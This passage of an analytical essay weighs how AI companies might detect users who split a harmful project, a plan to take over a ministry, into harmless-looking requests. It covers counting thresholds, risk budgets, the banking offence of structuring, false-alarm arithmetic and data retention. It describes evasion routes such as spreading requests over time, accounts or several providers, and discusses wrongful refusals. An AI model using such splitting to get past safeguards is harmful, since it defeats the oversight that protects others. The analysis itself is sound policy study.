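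A single wrongful refusal does less damage when it comes from an AI system than when it keeps a record secret. A requester usually cannot get a secret record anywhere else, while a novelist can rephrase the request, try another company's system or write the decree herself. But a popular system can wrongly refuse a great many requests, and Askell and colleagues warn that a refusal is never automatically the safe choice.

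David Pozen's complaint that mosaic claims are unfalsifiable applies fully to AI assistance. Almost any request could be part of some plot, so no one can prove a safety team wrong if it never has to name the plot.

### Counting requests with a clock

A company could review any account with more than three requests in 30 days about how a ministry is run. Software could apply this rule without interpreting anything, and users could know it in advance, just as companies that sell data know the limits in the Justice Department's bulk-data rule.

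But the questions that Orin Kerr, and Justice Kagan in footnote 9, raised about location tracking all apply here too. A single message asking for all four documents counts as one request. A group can wait until the thirty-first day to make its fourth request, and two colleagues with separate accounts can make two requests each. Meanwhile, a civil servant who uses the system at work may pass the limit in a single morning.

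The rule does badly because the number of requests has little to do with the harm. A threshold makes more sense when the harm comes from quantity. Suppose a company limits how many private individuals one account can have an AI agent investigate in a month. A journalist might need ten and a landlord five, but someone trying to unmask every critic of a government needs thousands. That person could open more accounts, but would need hundreds, and the company can look for that.

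### A rule for the first request

Under *Chatrie*, every request for phone location records is a search, however small, so officers gain nothing by splitting a large request into smaller ones. An AI company can remove the same incentive for users by having its assistant refuse a whole category of help from the first request.

Askell and colleagues usually prefer judgement to rules, but they give three reasons for having some firm rules: mistakes may do great harm, individual judgement may not be reliable enough, and without firm commitments people have an incentive to manipulate the model. All three apply to weapons that could kill large numbers of people, and the document bans "serious uplift" to anyone trying to make them. Splitting a project into small requests remains partly a problem even under this ban, because someone has to decide what counts as serious uplift, and help with a small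 part might not count.

In the ministry case, the main difficulty is deciding which category of requests to refuse. A rule against all help with organising government would turn away civil servants, students and journalists every day. A much narrower rule might cover, for example, decrees that suspend courts or elections and are meant for actual use, which would seldom affect a transition team. But a company would probably want to exempt fiction, and a plotter can claim to be writing a novel.

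AI companies also have nobody like the magistrate, who under *Chatrie* can still let officers with a good reason get the records. If a company has no way to approve justified requests, a rule for the first request is a ban. It could create an approval process for some customers. A transition team might sign a contract, show that it represents an elected government and receive help that the company denies to anonymous accounts. Most novelists and historians would find it harder to prove what they are doing, so such a rule would mainly burden private individuals.

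### A running total of risk

A privacy budget defeats splitting by adding up the privacy loss from every answer. Suppose an AI company added up risk the same way. It scores the ministry's structure at 1, the decree at 5, the staffing plan at 2 and the broadcast schedule at 2, and reviews any account whose total exceeds 9. The fourth request brings the total to 10. Splitting the decree into five requests, each scoring 1, would not change the total.

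The arithmetic is much weaker than it looks. The limit on total privacy loss is proved, but nobody has proved anything similar for the risk of helping somebody. The scores are also guesses, and the mosaic theory implies that four documents together may be more dangerous than the sum of their scores suggests.

Ordinary use also adds up. If each routine office request scores 0.01, a civil servant who makes 20 a day gains 0.2 a day and passes 9 after about six weeks. If the company let scores expire after 30 days, she would never get above 6. But plotters who made their four requests 20 days apart would never have more than two counted at once, for a total of at most 7.

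A privacy budget also has to cover all questioners together, and a company with 100 million users cannot hold them to one shared limit without refusing nearly everyone.

### Bank deposits and the purpose of splitting

A reviewer using any of these five designs still has to decide how much danger the parts add up to. American banking law has an alternative test, based on why somebody divided the whole. Banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government, so people with more cash than that began to break it up to avoid the reports. In 1986 Congress made this a crime, known as structuring, which is now in section 5324 of title 31 of the United States Code.

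The leading case is about a gambler, Waldemar Ratzlaf, who owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and arrived with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him it would have to report a cash payment of that size but could accept a cashier's cheque, and it lent him a limousine and an employee to take him round the local banks. Because the banks also had to report large cash transactions, he bought a cheque for less than $10,000 at each of several banks.

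In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court overturned Ratzlaf's conviction by five votes to four. The law then punished only "willful" violations, so Justice Ginsburg held that prosecutors had to prove he knew structuring was illegal, not just that he wanted to avoid the reports. She pointed out that people may split deposits for reasons that are not wicked. A shopkeeper, for example, might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week because she fears a report would attract a tax audit.

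Congress removed that requirement for structuring later the same year. Prosecutors now have to show that a person split the money to avoid the report, but not that the person knew this was illegal or that the money came from crime.

This approach appeals to AI companies because it doesn't require them to predict a coup. Suppose the user first asks for all four documents as a single plan to take over a ministry, and the model refuses. The next day he asks for them one at a time without mentioning the plan. That sequence is good evidence that he split up the request to get around the refusal, and the company can act on it without knowing exactly what he intends.

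The comparison fails for users who never asked for the whole. Few people have an innocent reason to buy a string of cheques just under $10,000 on one day, but nearly everyone uses an AI system in small steps, because they think of the next question after reading the last answer. Bank customers can also look up the amount that triggers a report. AI users have no published limit, so it is harder to show they were trying to stay under one. Someone who splits a request after a refusal may also be working around a mistake. If a model wrongly refuses a historian's question about a coup, the historian will naturally try asking for less.

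The banking rule has also caught innocent people. Federal tax agents seized money from small businesses that had done nothing except make frequent deposits of less than $10,000. In 2019 Congress restricted those seizures to money that came from an illegal source or that someone had split up to conceal another crime. The agents can therefore no longer seize money just because its owner meant to avoid a report.

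The reporting of large deposits may be a more useful model for AI companies than the offence itself. A deposit of more than $10,000 is legal, and the bank accepts it and files a form. An AI company could likewise answer a user's fourth request and have somebody review the account afterwards. A crude threshold does less harm when crossing it leads to a review instead of a refusal, although reading someone's conversations is far more intrusive than recording a deposit.

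### A hundred thousand false alarms

Any check on all users has to find very few plotters among very many other people. Suppose a system has 100 million users, and ten of them are planning to seize power. The company runs a check that detects 99% of plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. Both percentages are invented, and the first is generous.

On average, the check flags 9.9 of the ten plotters and 0.1% of the other 99,999,990 users, which is about 100,000 people. A flagged user therefore has about one chance in 10,000 of being a plotter.

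A second check with the same error rates clears all but 100 of the innocent users if its mistakes are independent of the first check's, but leaves 50,000 of them under suspicion if it repeats half of those mistakes.

| Checks passed through | Plotters flagged | Innocent users flagged | Chance that a flagged user is a plotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 9.9 | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two independent checks | 9.8 | 100 | 1 in 11 |
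| Two checks that share half their mistakes | 9.8 | 50,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

Nearly all the benefit of a second check comes from its independence, which is hard to achieve. A second model that reads the same chapter of a thriller will probably be misled by the same decree, like a Guantánamo witness who repeats another prisoner's story. A useful check would draw on other information, such as whether a publisher or a government office pays for the account, or whether the country has just held an election.

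Human review is slower but feasible. At 20 minutes per flagged user, 100,000 cases would take about 33,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 20 people. If the company repeated the check every month and its mistakes fell on different people each time, it would flag 1.2 million innocent users a year.

The company's response to a flag matters as much as the flag's accuracy. After a single check, any measure the company takes affects about 10,000 innocent people for every plotter. The measure is worthwhile only if stopping a plotter prevents more than 10,000 times the harm it does to one innocent user. A short question about the purpose of the work might well pass that test, since answering takes most people a minute. Reporting 100,000 people to the police on such evidence would not be acceptable. After two independent checks, about ten innocent people are flagged for each plotter, and the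 company can justify a closer look at the flagged accounts.

Plotters would also adapt. If they learned to avoid each check half the time, two independent checks would catch only 2.5 of the ten on average, and would still flag the same 100 innocent users.

The result depends heavily on which group the company starts from. Ten plotters among all users is a rate of one in ten million. If only 20,000 people ask for all four ministry documents, and the ten plotters are among them, the rate is one in 2,000. This is the best argument for judging the series of requests as a whole, because doing so excludes most bystanders before any check begins. It still leaves 1,999 innocent people for each plotter, and they are the transition teams, novelists and historians who would be hardest to clear.

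### Helping someone is different from disclosing a fact

Most of these legal designs come from rules about information, but an AI system can draft a document without revealing anything. A disclosed secret can do harm whoever holds it, and it can't be taken back, whereas a draft decree has no effect until somebody signs it and others enforce it. Askell and colleagues treat harm that a model causes directly as generally worse than harm that another person freely chooses to do with its help. They compare a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a class that a burglar happens to attend.

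This difference does not always favour the person asking for help, because sometimes a plot lacks labour rather than facts. Askell and colleagues point out that people who seized power illegitimately have needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and citizens, who could refuse. They want the model to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such projects require, because an AI system that does the officials' work could remove this check. On this view, a staffing plan can matter even if every fact in it is public.

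Yet the officials in that argument usually knew the context of their work. A clerk who drafts a decree knows which minister wants it, the date and whether there has been an election, but a model may have none of this information. The comparison with clerks therefore gives the model more reason to ask what a document is for than to guess its purpose from its subject.

There is also more time to decide whether to help someone than whether to disclose information. If a model refuses to write the last of four documents, the plotters have an unfinished plan and must do the rest themselves. A company can often wait for better evidence, at least when the early requests are for things like an organisation chart.

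### No company sees everything

A user can take the decree to one company's system, the staffing plan to another's and the broadcast schedule to a model on his own computer. Each system then receives only one harmless request, so a rule for judging the requests together never applies. Separate privacy budgets and separate counts of data sales have the same weakness.

Even one company may not have the full series of requests. OpenAI explained in the 2025 Model Spec that when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the system shortens it, keeping what is newest and most relevant. A request from five weeks ago might therefore be gone. Some business customers also want the provider to store nothing, which would prevent it from comparing today's requests with last month's. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' documents, recorded an OpenAI article of 19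 August 2026 titled "Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models".

The usual argument for an incomplete check, that it catches careless people and makes careful ones work harder, is weaker for AI assistance than for burglar alarms because the careless people here are mostly innocent. A novelist has no reason to spread her research over several companies, so her account contains the whole suspicious series, while a cautious plotter's contains only part of it. The better plotters get at splitting their requests, the more a company's flags will fall on other people.

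Companies could close the gap by pooling their records. But that would create a combined file on hundreds of millions of people, which is what the German constitutional court feared when it restricted the linking of census answers.

### The history that aggregate judgement needs

To judge a user's requests over six weeks, a company has to keep them for that long. To find ten plotters, it would have to keep the requests of all 100 million users, since it does not know in advance whom to watch. Judges in the location cases tried to protect this kind of record, and a history of someone's conversations with an AI system can reveal more than their movements. It can show, for example, why a woman made a clinic visit that appears in her location records.

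An assistant can limit the problem by judging only the current conversation, which it has to process anyway. This catches a user who asks for all four documents in one afternoon but not one who spreads the requests over six weeks.

Another way to judge requests together is to use the memories that some users have allowed a system to keep, but OpenAI's own rules suggest a difficulty with this. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the October 2026 version tells models not to use context "merely because it is available" and to respect "contextual integrity", the idea that information suited to one setting may be out of place in another. For example, if a woman has told the system that she is pregnant, a message it drafts to her colleagues must not reveal this. These rules govern how a model answers, so they do not forbid a company from searching old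 conversations for signs of a plot. But the reasoning behind them counts against such searches, because users did not share those details in order to be investigated.

KIberblick reports that, under the same section, the model should keep what a user said separate from what it has only inferred. This rule would improve any such search, because a record that a user "wants to cancel the election" is much stronger evidence of his intent if he said so himself than if a model concluded it from a chapter of his novel.

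A company could also delete the text and keep only a running score. That would protect privacy much better, but a reviewer who sees an account at 10 against a limit of 9 couldn't tell which requests produced the score, or whether they were for a thriller. The reviewer therefore couldn't record a reason for the user to rebut. Keeping the text would let the company explain its decisions, but the police could demand it and hackers could steal it. The company could start saving text only after an account first looks suspicious, but in the ministry case that happens near the end, after the earlier requests have been deleted.
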